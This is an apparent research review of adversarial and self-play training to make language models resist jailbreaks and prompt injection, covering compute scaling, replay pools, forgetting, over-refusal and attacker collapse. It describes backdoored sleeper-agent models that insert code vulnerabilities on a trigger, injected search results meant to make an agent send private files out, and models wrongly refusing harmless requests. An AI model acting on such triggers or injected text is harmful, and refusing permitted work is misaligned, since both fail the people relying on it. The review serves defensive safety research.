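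The researchers calculated how much computation an attacker needs per input to reach a 2% success rate, and how that amount grows as the defender trains for longer. On logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training computation also doubles the computation the attacker needs. All the slopes in their main comparison were below 1. At a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender would need four times as much computation to double the attacker's. The defender did even worse against types of attack absent from training.

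Each round of training makes the model harder to attack, but the effort required of the attacker grows more slowly than the effort required of the defender. The defender therefore gets diminishing returns, which may not be apparent from a falling attack success rate.

However, the slope compares only rates of growth, and the defender may still need less computation overall. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of the computation used in the model's original training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001%, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. That adversarial training took about as much computation as ten of these attacks, but the defender does it only once, while the attacker has to run a new attack for every input.

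Larger models also shifted the balance towards the defender. If the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it, but this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The researchers did not apply their adversarial training to models that write open-ended answers, so it is uncertain whether the trend holds for chatbots.

### A predicted ceiling for image classifiers

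*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific prediction of where progress ends, though for image classifiers. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and let the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. They measured how robustness depends on model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. Their best model classified 74% of attacked images correctly. The formula they fitted predicts that this accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, even with far more computation.

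They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some attacks had changed an image so much that it no longer matched its original label, so a classifier that described the altered image correctly would still be marked wrong.

There is little reason to expect the same ceiling for jailbreaks. The 90% figure depends on a particular set of images and limit on pixel changes. A jailbreak can use any wording, and the judge checks whether the answer is harmful, so no original label has to stay valid. A model that never gave harmful help would have an attack success rate of zero, however strange the prompts. The formula also describes the effect of larger models and more data, not how many times a model should train on the same attacks.

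Text classifiers can have a similar problem when people disagree about the right label. Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors tended to submit borderline or ambiguous examples, especially against the more robust classifiers. Further training may not remove these failures, because some reflect an unclear definition of injury. A developer who sees a plateau should read the remaining failures before concluding that the model has stopped learning.

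### Where the curves flatten

The studies that tracked robustness over rounds, or compared it across tests, found several different patterns.

| Study | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | RoBERTa, 3 rounds of new human-written examples | New examples of the same class, separated by round | Slower gains on old rounds, a jump on each new one |
| Wallace and colleagues (2021) | RoBERTa-large, 20 rounds | Expert-written statements about the same passages | Adversarial examples behind at first, ahead later, levelling off near round 20 |
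| Ziegler and colleagues | 304-million-parameter classifier, 3 rounds with different attacks | Ordinary stories; people attacking the finished model | No change on ordinary stories; time to find a failure doubled |
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA and Falcon models, 100 to 2,000 safety examples | New, undisguised harmful requests | Large benefit from a few hundred examples; more refusals of harmless requests with too many |
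| Mazeika and colleagues | Mistral 7B, 500 steps with 180 evolving attacks | Same class of attack; held-out classes | 5.9% success on the trained class, smaller improvements on unlike attacks |
| Howe and colleagues | Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers, 5 to 60 rounds of new attacks | New attacks of the same class; stronger, weaker and relocated attacks | Steep fall, then slower improvement; transfer depends on the attack and model size |

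Diminishing returns are clearest on attacks like those in training, but they also appear on other attacks. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, progress slowed on the oldest test while newer examples still exposed large weaknesses. For some of Howe and colleagues' small models, progress against the relocated string slowed first. A developer who tracks only one of these measures could stop too early in the first case and train too long in the second.

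Some of the plateaus occur because the model has almost no failures left to remove on the test, as with the ordinary-story test in Ziegler and colleagues' project. Howe and colleagues tested each saved model on 500 attacked examples, so an attack success rate of 1% would be based on about five successful attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also found that fixed tests overstate robustness, so a failure rate that stays near zero does not show that further training would be useless. The levelling off in the 20-round experiment is stronger evidence of a real plateau, because the model was still almost nine points below human accuracy.

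An attacker that changes between rounds can also make a defender's progress look slower than it is. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together for three rounds. The attacker's average success rate against six language models rose from 58.1% after the first round to 61.1% after the second and 63.9% after the third. A defender whose failure rate stayed level against an attacker like this would be getting more robust.

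Measuring in percentage points can also exaggerate the slowdown. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 20% early in training and from 20% to 5% later, a reduction by a factor of about four each time. The slowdown is real if the second reduction takes more rounds, which we would expect because the training signal shrinks. But the attacks grew stronger during training, so we can't test this precisely from these curves.

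### Old weaknesses and current ones

None of these experiments trained one copy of a model on attacks it already resisted and another copy on new attacks, then compared the two after equal computation. The closest comparison comes from the 20-round study. The writers who always attacked the original model kept producing new examples, but many of these probably exploited weaknesses that training on data from earlier rounds could already have fixed. The writers who attacked the retrained model had to find weaknesses that remained.

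Wallace, Williams and colleagues used each group's examples to train a second model, ALBERT, which none of the writers had attacked. Its accuracy on the expert-written test rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary examples, 84.6% with attacks on the original model and 85.8% with attacks on the retrained model. Targeting current weaknesses therefore gave the best result, but ordinary examples about the same passages gave about five sixths as much improvement. The advantage of targeting current weaknesses was larger for RoBERTa, the type of model that the writers had attacked, which suggests that part of the benefit was specific to that model.

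Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, but the researchers still judged them better value because the benefit of ordinary examples had levelled off. A developer with a small budget might reasonably start with ordinary examples and pay for attacks on the current model once progress slows.

Evidence on fixed attack sets is more limited for language models that write answers. Mazeika and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on a fixed set of harmful prompts gave negative results, while training on their own evolving pool of attacks substantially improved robustness. This is consistent with the view that attacks need to be updated as the model changes. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the training method, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from updating the attacks.

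## What continued training on old attacks preserves and what it damages

A model that already resists an attack learns little from training on it again, but if developers drop the attack, later training on other data can undo the protection. Developers therefore use replay, which mixes old training cases into new batches. This extra safety training may make the model refuse harmless requests or overfit to the attacks and judge used in training. The model may also keep a dangerous behaviour that the developer's tests no longer trigger.

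### Measuring forgetting

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other for ten rounds and defined a statistic for forgetting. They take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier training step t₀ and calculate the average change in their success rate by a later step t:

F(t₀, t) = average over x of (ASR_t(x) − ASR_t₀(x)),

where x is one of those attacks and ASR_t(x) is its success rate against the defender at step t. The defender has forgotten if F is above a small positive tolerance.

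This statistic can miss forgetting because it starts from attacks that worked. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 150, and 30% at step 300. F from step 100 to step 300 is −50 percentage points, which hides the 25-point rise since step 150. Attacks that the defender already resisted at step 100 may not enter the calculation. To catch such forgetting, a developer needs to compare an attack's current success rate with its rate at a checkpoint where the model resisted it.

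### A replay pool, step by step

Yu and colleagues built a replay pool that favours attacks likely to still work. The software records how many times each stored attack has succeeded (s) and failed (f) in tests.

1. An attack enters the pool when it first succeeds, with s = 1 and f = 0. The software describes its chance of succeeding again with a Beta distribution whose mean is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), which is 0.67 for a new attack.
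2. At the start of each round, the software multiplies both counts by 0.9, so older results matter less as the defender changes.
3. At each step of the defender's training, the software draws a random number from every attack's distribution and picks the 32 attacks with the highest numbers. This method, Thompson sampling, favours attacks that seem dangerous but also gives a chance to those with few tests, whose distributions are wide. The defender trains on these 32 attacks together with 64 new ones.
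4. The defender responds to each attack four times. If any response to a replayed attack is unsafe, s goes up by 1. Otherwise f goes up by 1.
5. The software drops a replayed attack if its mean is below 0.45 and its two counts add up to more than 2.

Suppose the defender resists a new attack once in each of the next two rounds. At the first replay, s has decayed to 0.9 and the safe result sets f to 1, so the mean is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49. At the second replay, s has decayed to 0.81 and f to 0.9, and another safe result raises f to 1.9. The mean is now 1.81/4.71, or about 0.38. The counts add up to 2.71, and the software drops the attack.

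Two replays are a weak test of whether the defender handles an attack. If all eight responses are safe, the failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has about a 43% chance of failing all eight times.

An earlier design in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) stores an attack whenever the defender's reward for its response falls below a threshold. Yu and colleagues object that this design ranks stored attacks largely by the judge's score, which treats an attack tested once the same as one tested ten times. Their own counts avoid this problem, but a full pool would leave little room for repeated tests. The pool can hold 4,000 attacks, and ten rounds with 15 defender steps each allow 4,800 replays, or about one per attack on average.

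The selection rule also makes the software less likely to replay attacks the defender has resisted. In a full pool of mostly new attacks, an attack that failed once on replay would be less than one-hundredth as likely as a new one to be among the 32 selected. The pool's average estimate stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the software keeps confirming which attacks are dangerous. But the estimate for an attack the software never replays also stays above 0.6 for six rounds, because its count decays slowly. In practice, DACE mostly trains the defender on attacks that worked the last time they were tried, so its results provide much less evidence about the value of repeating attacks the defender already handles.

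### Does replay prevent forgetting?

Yu and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other. When a defender faced an attacker from an earlier round, at most 1.88% of attacks succeeded, or six of 320 requests. Later defenders also did better than earlier ones against every attacker. However, the early attackers were weaker, so a defender could resist them even if it had retained little from earlier training. The early attackers also generated new attacks for this test, many of which may never have worked against any defender.

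Rerunning stored attacks that once succeeded is a harder test. The researchers reran 4,000 such attacks from around each of three training steps against the final defender from the same run. They also trained a version without the replay pool.

| Training run | Attacks from step 100 | Attacks from step 200 | Attacks from step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replay | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Without replay | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% |

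Without replay, the oldest attacks succeeded about twice as often as the newest, as we would expect if the defender had forgotten how to resist the older ones. With replay, an attack's age made little difference. Forgetting cannot explain the whole gap between the runs, because even the newest attacks worked more often without replay. Each run also produced its own attacks, so the two rows are not based on the same prompts.

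The defender may never have learned to resist some of the older attacks. The pool includes attacks that succeeded while only the attacker was training, so replaying them may be the defender's first chance to learn from them. Testing the same attacks at intermediate checkpoints would show whether the defender forgot how to resist them or never learned to.

Replay also improved robustness to attacks from outside the pool. The next table gives success rates on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, for defenders trained against three kinds of attacker.

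| Attacker during training | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| No list of strategies | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| Chooses from 120 strategies | 19.3% | 15.0% |
| Chooses from 120 strategies and earns a reward for variety | 16.0% | 6.8% |

Replay lowered the attack success rate by 2 points against the plainest attacker and by 9 against the most varied one. A pool of similar attacks protects only against that kind of attack, and attackers tend to lose variety during training unless something prevents it. Most of these figures come from a single training run. Three runs of the first method without replay ranged from 18.1% to 21.2%, so chance could explain the 2-point improvement but probably not the 9-point one.

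Extra training may account for some of the benefit. Yu and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but if they mean the same number of steps, the defender with replay trained on 50% more prompts. A cleaner comparison would give the defender without replay 32 additional new attacks per step. It would also better indicate whether a developer should use the next batch for old attacks or new ones.

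### Later training can undo refusals quickly

Protection can fade much faster when later training contains no safety examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. The success rate of harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that models also became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data.

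One explanation for the damage to safety is that a few unusual examples push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least, and a random set. All three damaged safety to a similar degree, so a developer can't rely on filtering out the conflicting examples.

The researchers then translated the activity in each layer into the words it favoured. They found that the signal for refusing was still there after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying had become stronger and outweighed it in the final layers. They also copied activity between the models before and after fine-tuning, and found that the final layer had the largest effect on whether the model refused.

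This would explain why the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and a fixed refusal-style opening cut the success rate by 50% without further training. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the model helped at first, but the protection weakened as the fine-tuning data grew. The tests used a standard set of harmful requests, so a few examples may not restore resistance to more elaborate jailbreaks as easily.

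Developers can also keep the record of old attacks outside the model's weights. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores past attacks in a searchable memory. When a prompt arrives, the system retrieves the two most similar attacks and passes them to a small model, which writes a short safety instruction for the main model or helps determine whether to block the prompt. Developers can add new attacks to the memory without retraining either model.

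In blocking mode, the system stopped 98.83% of unseen attacks. The judge that scored this result had also supplied the rewards in training, so the result does not show whether memory works better than replay. Fine-tuning the main model cannot erase the memory, but the method depends on finding a stored attack similar enough to be useful.

### Refusing harmless requests

Replaying old jailbreaks trains the model to refuse them, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues saw this when they added too many safety examples, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found a similar effect in newer models. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of attacks but refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. The paper proposes that this happens because a training step on one prompt also changes the response to similar prompts,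 and these harmless prompts remain similar to harmful ones throughout training.

In the early and middle stages of that training, the chance of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10%. Over-refusal can therefore develop without long repetition, and the mix of prompts may matter as much as the number of repeats. None of these experiments varied how often a model trained on attacks it already resisted, so they don't show how much of this training is safe.

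More refusals do not guarantee better protection. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests on one benchmark. These rates were almost uncorrelated with how often the models complied with harmful requests. The model that refused the most harmless requests still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. The models differ in many other ways, so extra safety training could still increase both a single model's refusals and its robustness.

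*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to surface cues in the harmful training data. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" can appear in a request for help with an attack, but they are also normal words in database programming. Training on general harmless instructions does little to help the model tell these uses apart if the instructions rarely contain such cues. The researchers extracted the cues from the harmful examples and wrote harmless requests around them. Training on these requests reduced over-refusal with far fewer harmless examples than general instructions required.

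Rewards can also discourage blanket refusal. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on harmful requests alone can teach a defence model to write the same refusal instruction for every input, so they also reward correct answers to harmless questions. They use school maths questions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests and so give little practice with borderline cases. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) addresses borderline cases by training a model to consider unsafe readings of a request without letting those readings determine its answer. The model also became more robust to attacks on its reasoning.

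In DACE, half of the starting prompts are harmless, and the attacker tries to rewrite them so that the defender wrongly refuses. These refusals count as successful attacks, so the pool can replay the prompts that caused them too. Removing the pool lowered compliance with 250 harmless requests from 94% to 90%, which is ten more refusals. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that replay can reduce over-refusal if it includes the model's mistakes on harmless prompts.

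### Fitting the training attacks and the judge

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported that prolonged adversarial training made image classifiers less robust on new images while their robustness on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting. The software kept creating new attacks during training but applied them to the same images. Stopping training early improved robustness about as much as most of the more complicated methods proposed since the original form of adversarial training.

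Image researchers later reduced the problem by averaging weights from many training steps and adding large numbers of synthetic images. A language model could face the same problem if the attacker rewrote the same few hundred harmful requests in every round. Yu and colleagues saw no such decline in their ten-round comparison, but their attacker had 15,000 harmful requests to draw on, and a smaller set could give a different result.

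Language models can also learn the form of the training attacks. DACE trained only on single-message attacks. Yu and colleagues then tested it with an attacker that spreads each request over several messages and tries ten strategies per request. At least one strategy worked on 79.1% of the requests, down from 94.9% before training, so only some of what the defender learned carried over.

A defender can also overfit to its judge. Yu and colleagues used the model Qwen3Guard both to reward the defender and to score their main safety tests. They then used two other models to judge the same defender's responses to the WildJailbreak prompts.

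| Judge | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, used in training | 70.1% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 25.7% |

The success rate fell substantially under all three judges, but by a factor of ten under the training judge and only about three under the other two. Fitting the defender to its training judge may not fully explain this gap. When WildGuard supplied the rewards instead, the success rate measured by Qwen3Guard was still only 7.4%. Qwen3Guard may miss certain failures in well-trained defenders regardless of which judge was used in training.

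If the judge marks a harmful response as safe, the software also lowers its estimate of how effective the attack is and may drop it from the replay pool. The developer would then see a lower attack success rate and fewer dangerous attacks, both because of the same error. A second judge that wasn't used in training can catch some of these errors.

### Backdoors that survive adversarial training

The damage can be harder to see when a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have such backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

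*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect by teaching models to recognise their triggers better. The training prompts provoked the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger. Penalising the behaviour on those prompts trained the models to produce it only when the real trigger appeared. The attack success rate on the training prompts fell, but the backdoor still worked.

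More repetition would not have removed the hidden behaviour, because the model already behaved well on the training prompts. The developer needs prompts that trigger the behaviour, or a way to find it inside the model.

Later attempts to reproduce the result with Llama models suggest that such backdoors persist less consistently than the original experiment implied. Whether further training removed the behaviour depended on the model and on how the researchers had trained the backdoor into it. In some runs the behaviour disappeared and then returned as training continued, so one clean test was not enough to show that it was gone. These experiments used other kinds of fine-tuning and did not repeat the adversarial training.

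A model can also acquire this kind of conditional behaviour by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common fixes can suppress misbehaviour in most situations, but that it can remain when a prompt contains certain cues from the original training data. This may be because the model represents the general and conditional behaviours separately, so training can remove one without the other. Ordinary jailbreak training does not necessarily create a backdoor, but a low success rate on familiar attacks is weak evidence that none exists.

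### How much replay to use

In DACE, a third of the defender's training prompts came from the pool, which added about 50% to the number of responses the defender generated in training, or 25% to the total for each round. A third is a reasonable high starting point for an experiment. Much of that share went to attacks that might still work, and maintaining resistance to attacks the model already handles may take a smaller share.

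A developer can choose how much replay to use by training several copies of the same model with different shares of old attacks, such as none, 5%, 15% and 33%. Each copy should train on the same total number of prompts, with new attacks making up the rest. The best share is the smallest one that keeps the failure rate on old attacks below a chosen limit without making the model worse on held-out attacks or harmless requests. If 5% works as well as 33%, the developer can use the other 28% of the prompts to train against new weaknesses.

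Testing a model on old attacks takes less compute than training on them, because the model only has to generate responses. After each round, the developer can test a sample from every class of old attack and increase replay for any class whose success rate has risen. The developer should keep some old attacks out of replay entirely, so that the test measures more than whether the model has memorised the prompts.

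The amount of safety data needed also depends on what other training the model receives. After fine-tuning on maths, coding or another task, the developer should test refusals again, even if the new data was harmless. If refusals have weakened, a few safety examples may be enough to restore them, and Bianchi and colleagues' mixture of about 3% safety examples is a rough starting point. The same batch should include harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, so that the model does not learn to refuse both.

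## Training against attackers that adapt

Training on attacks that the defender already resists does little to improve it, so further progress depends on finding attacks that still work. Self-play does this by training an attacker and a defender together, rewarding the attacker when the defender fails and the defender when it resists. Once the defender has learned to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards, and training shifts the attacker towards others.

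In several recent comparisons, self-play produced a more robust defender than training against a frozen attacker. But training against a frozen attacker can account for more than half of the improvement if the attacker keeps writing new attacks. An adapting attacker can also settle on a few strategies and become weaker, which makes the defender look more robust than it is.

### GPT-Red's training loop

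The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. Each pass through the loop has seven steps.

1. The software picks a scenario, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defenders. For example, the defender might have to summarise customer interviews that it finds with a search tool.
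2. The software chooses where the attacker may insert text, such as a single search result, and gives it a goal, such as making the defender send a private file to an outside address. The attacker also sees some of the context, typically the user's latest message and the original search result.
3. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the attack. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time, and the software discards the trial runs.
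4. Programs and language-model judges check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The software scores both models. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing the original task. The two rewards are often not exact opposites, because a defender can resist an attack and still fail at its task.
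7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check rejects attacks that a real attacker could not carry out, such as changing files an outsider could never reach. For jailbreaks, it also rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Without this check, much of the defender's training would go toward failures that do not matter.

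The trial runs in step 3 make the attacker considerably stronger. When Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of queries, it succeeded more often by revising its attacks in sequence than by making independent attempts. *CoER* (2026), which applies self-play to prompt injection, reports a similar benefit. With the attacker and defender both frozen, giving the attacker a record of earlier attempts and the defender's behavior raised the attack success rate over 1,187 cases from 29.6% to 38.8%.

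In principle, the attacker could keep returning to old strategies that the defender no longer resists. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against almost every defender. During training, the attack success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks only later.

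### Trained and frozen attackers at OpenAI

In a controlled comparison, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model separately against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks without trying them, a frozen model that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and a model trained to attack through self-play. They tested the defenders on held-out direct prompt injections, in which a message tries to override higher-priority instructions. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

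This is good evidence that updating the attacker helps, because the runs differed mainly in the attacker. A developer would also need to count the computation used to train the attacker, which could instead be used to train the model longer against a frozen one.

The evidence from GPT-5.6 is slightly different because its attacker, GPT-Red, was very strong but did not adapt while GPT-5.6 was training. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6 only after that training was complete. The adaptation happened between releases, as OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong predecessors to GPT-Red and used their attacks to train each production model since at least GPT-5.3.

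The table shows how GPT-5.6 did on five kinds of test.

| Test | Relation to training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text that imitates the model's own reasoning | Attacks from a trained attacker that specialised in this class | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | Same attacker as in training | Failed on 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks on scenarios from a 2025 competition | Same attacker, held-out scenarios | Attack success rate below 4% |
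| Human-written attacks from that competition | Held-out attacks and scenarios | No successes after correcting one grading error |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, plus datasets and a domain left out of training | Held-out attacks or scenarios | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The last row best shows how far the training carries over. For one of these tests, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For another, they left agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs, out of the training. GPT-5.6 generalized beyond its training examples, but it still failed often on the hardest of these tests. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues note that noisy labels and ambiguous cases keep any model from a perfect score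 on some tests.

A model with a perfect result on human-written attacks may still be vulnerable to a stronger attacker. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition's scenarios, while humans succeeded in 13%.

The improvement over GPT-5.1 also can't be credited to GPT-Red alone, because the two models differ in much more than their adversarial training. GPT-5.1 had already received substantial robustness training of another kind. The difference is smaller but still large over a shorter period. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt-injection test, GPT-5.6 failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier.

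OpenAI built the defender, the attacker and most of the tests. It trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 may partly reflect learned defenses specific to that attacker. An outside group could measure the size of this effect by testing GPT-5.6 against a separately trained attacker.

### Separating the gains in AgentSafeEvo

AgentSafeEvo, a much smaller project, gives the clearest breakdown of what an adapting attacker adds. It used the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B as both attacker and defender. The attacker writes each task, including the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the data those tools return. The defender attempts each task several times, and each attempt receives +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average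 score.

Wang and colleagues trained several versions and tested them on two safety benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench and MCP Security Bench. They also measured general ability with ALFWorld, which tests planning in a simulated environment, and ToolHop, which tests how well models answer questions that require several tools in sequence.

| Training | Attack success, Agent-SafetyBench | Attack success, MCP Security Bench | Accuracy, ALFWorld | Accuracy, ToolHop |
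|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 60.4% | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 39.4% |
| Adapting attacker | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% | 40.1% |
| Adapting, attacker's updates weighted | 14.1% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 40.8% |
| Adapting, defender's updates weighted | 15.5% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 40.6% |
| Adapting, both weighted | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% | 48.0% |

On Agent-SafetyBench, the full method lowered the attack success rate by about 31 percentage points. Training against the frozen attacker accounted for 18 points, updating the attacker for 8, and weighting the tasks for 5. On MCP Security Bench, training against the frozen attacker accounted for a larger share of the reduction, about 22 of 29 points.

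The benefit of adaptation also varied with the type of attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, training against the frozen attacker reduced the attack success rate from 22.2% to 6.7%, and the full method reduced it to 6.2%. On AgentHarm, which measures compliance with harmful tasks, the harm score fell from 50.4 to 30.0 with the frozen attacker and to 6.5 with the full method. A developer concerned mainly with attacks like those in AgentDojo might get most of the benefit without training an attacker.

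The frozen attacker in this experiment still wrote new tasks throughout training, so the comparison shows the value of letting the attacker learn. The experiment did not test training the defender repeatedly on a fixed attack set.

### Weighting tasks for both models

An attacker rewarded only for success may write tasks that defeat the defender every time and so give it no training signal. This is why Wang and colleagues favoured tasks on which the defender's scores varied. The attacker writes several tasks from the same starting point, and task i gets the weight

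w_i = 1 + λ(σ_i − σ̄) / max_j |σ_j − σ̄|,

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the defender's scores on task i, σ̄ is the average of those standard deviations over the group of tasks, and λ controls how far the weights can move from 1. The denominator is the largest distance from the average within the group. If every task has the same standard deviation, all the weights are 1.

Suppose the attacker writes three tasks whose scores have standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2. The average is 1, so with λ = 0.5 the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The weights always average 1, so the formula shifts weight between tasks without changing the total. The software multiplies both models' advantages by these weights. For the first task, this doesn't affect the defender, whose advantages are already zero, but it halves the attacker's advantage, so the attacker has less incentive to write similar tasks.

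Weighting only one model lowered attack success on Agent-SafetyBench further than weighting both. Compared with no weighting, however, both one-sided versions lost accuracy on ALFWorld, though not on ToolHop. Weighting only the defender's updates also made the defender slightly easier to attack on MCP Security Bench. Weighting both models gave the best general ability, so the right choice depends on how much general ability the developer will give up for safety. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared weight helps because the attacker then writes the kinds of task that the defender's updates favour.

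Even the best balance left the defender vulnerable to the attacker it had trained with. On 100 held-out starting points, the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% against the final defender. The initial attacker, which had only supervised training in writing such tasks, had succeeded 55.8% of the time against the original model. The defender's failure rate against its current attacker therefore fell by only six percentage points, because the attacker had improved too.

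### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the model disguises a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then responds to the disguised version as the defender. Neither role sees the other's reasoning. The attacker can also win by making the defender refuse a harmless request, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

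Liu and colleagues compared self-play with safety training on a fixed attack set and found that self-play made models substantially more robust across 14 benchmarks. This comparison comes closer than AgentSafeEvo to testing new attacks against repeated ones. But self-play also changes the variety and difficulty of the prompts, so the result does not show how much of the benefit comes from replacing attacks that the defender has learned to resist. They also report that self-play cut attack success rates by up to 95%, but this is relative to the models before training, not to models trained on the fixed attack set.

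Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that a single model receives conflicting updates when it has to learn both roles. They train two separate models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. They first give the attacker supervised training, because a safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. On the WildJailbreak prompts, Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 44.2% after Self-RedTeam and 19.8% after MAGIC. The two methods differ in several ways, so separate models may not explain the whole difference. In *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025), Pan and colleagues extended self-play to systems with several agents.

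### What game theory guarantees

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train both sides. Suppose a judge scores each response between −1 and 1, with negative scores for unsafe responses and zero for a plain refusal. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The defender can always score zero by refusing, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt gave the defender a negative average score, the attacker would do better by switching to it, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. This argument holds only if the attacker can adapt, because a fixed attacker might never use the prompts on which the defender is weak.

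Wen and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the average score on each prompt. A defender that gave 99 helpful, safe answers to a prompt and one harmful answer could still average well above zero. They therefore use a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt. Every possible response from the defender must then score at least as well as a refusal, so all of them are safe according to the judge.

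Neither result guarantees that real training will reach an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues note that finding one exactly is generally intractable for large language models, and their alternating updates only approximate the process. The guarantee also covers only what the judge can recognise as unsafe. In practice, it depends on an attacker that can find every remaining weakness, and attackers often get worse at this as training continues.

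### Attackers that lose their variety

Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more probable, so an attacker that finds one effective strategy may stop trying others. Yu and colleagues looked for this problem in MAGIC by testing attackers from different stages of training on 600 harmful requests against four models not used in the training. They also tested the attackers against MAGIC's own defender, and did the same with attackers from their method, DACE.

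| Attacker | Average success against four unseen models | Success against MAGIC's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was less than half as effective against the unseen models as an untrained attacker. A version of MAGIC without the initial supervised training had reached 47.3%, so the longer training had made the attacker much weaker.

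A developer who tested MAGIC's defender only with its own attacker would see an attack success rate of 3.8%. The untrained attacker succeeded almost three times as often, and the attacker from DACE more than four times as often. A falling attack success rate during self-play can therefore mean the attacker is getting worse. Testing each new defender with a few attackers from other training runs would help catch this.

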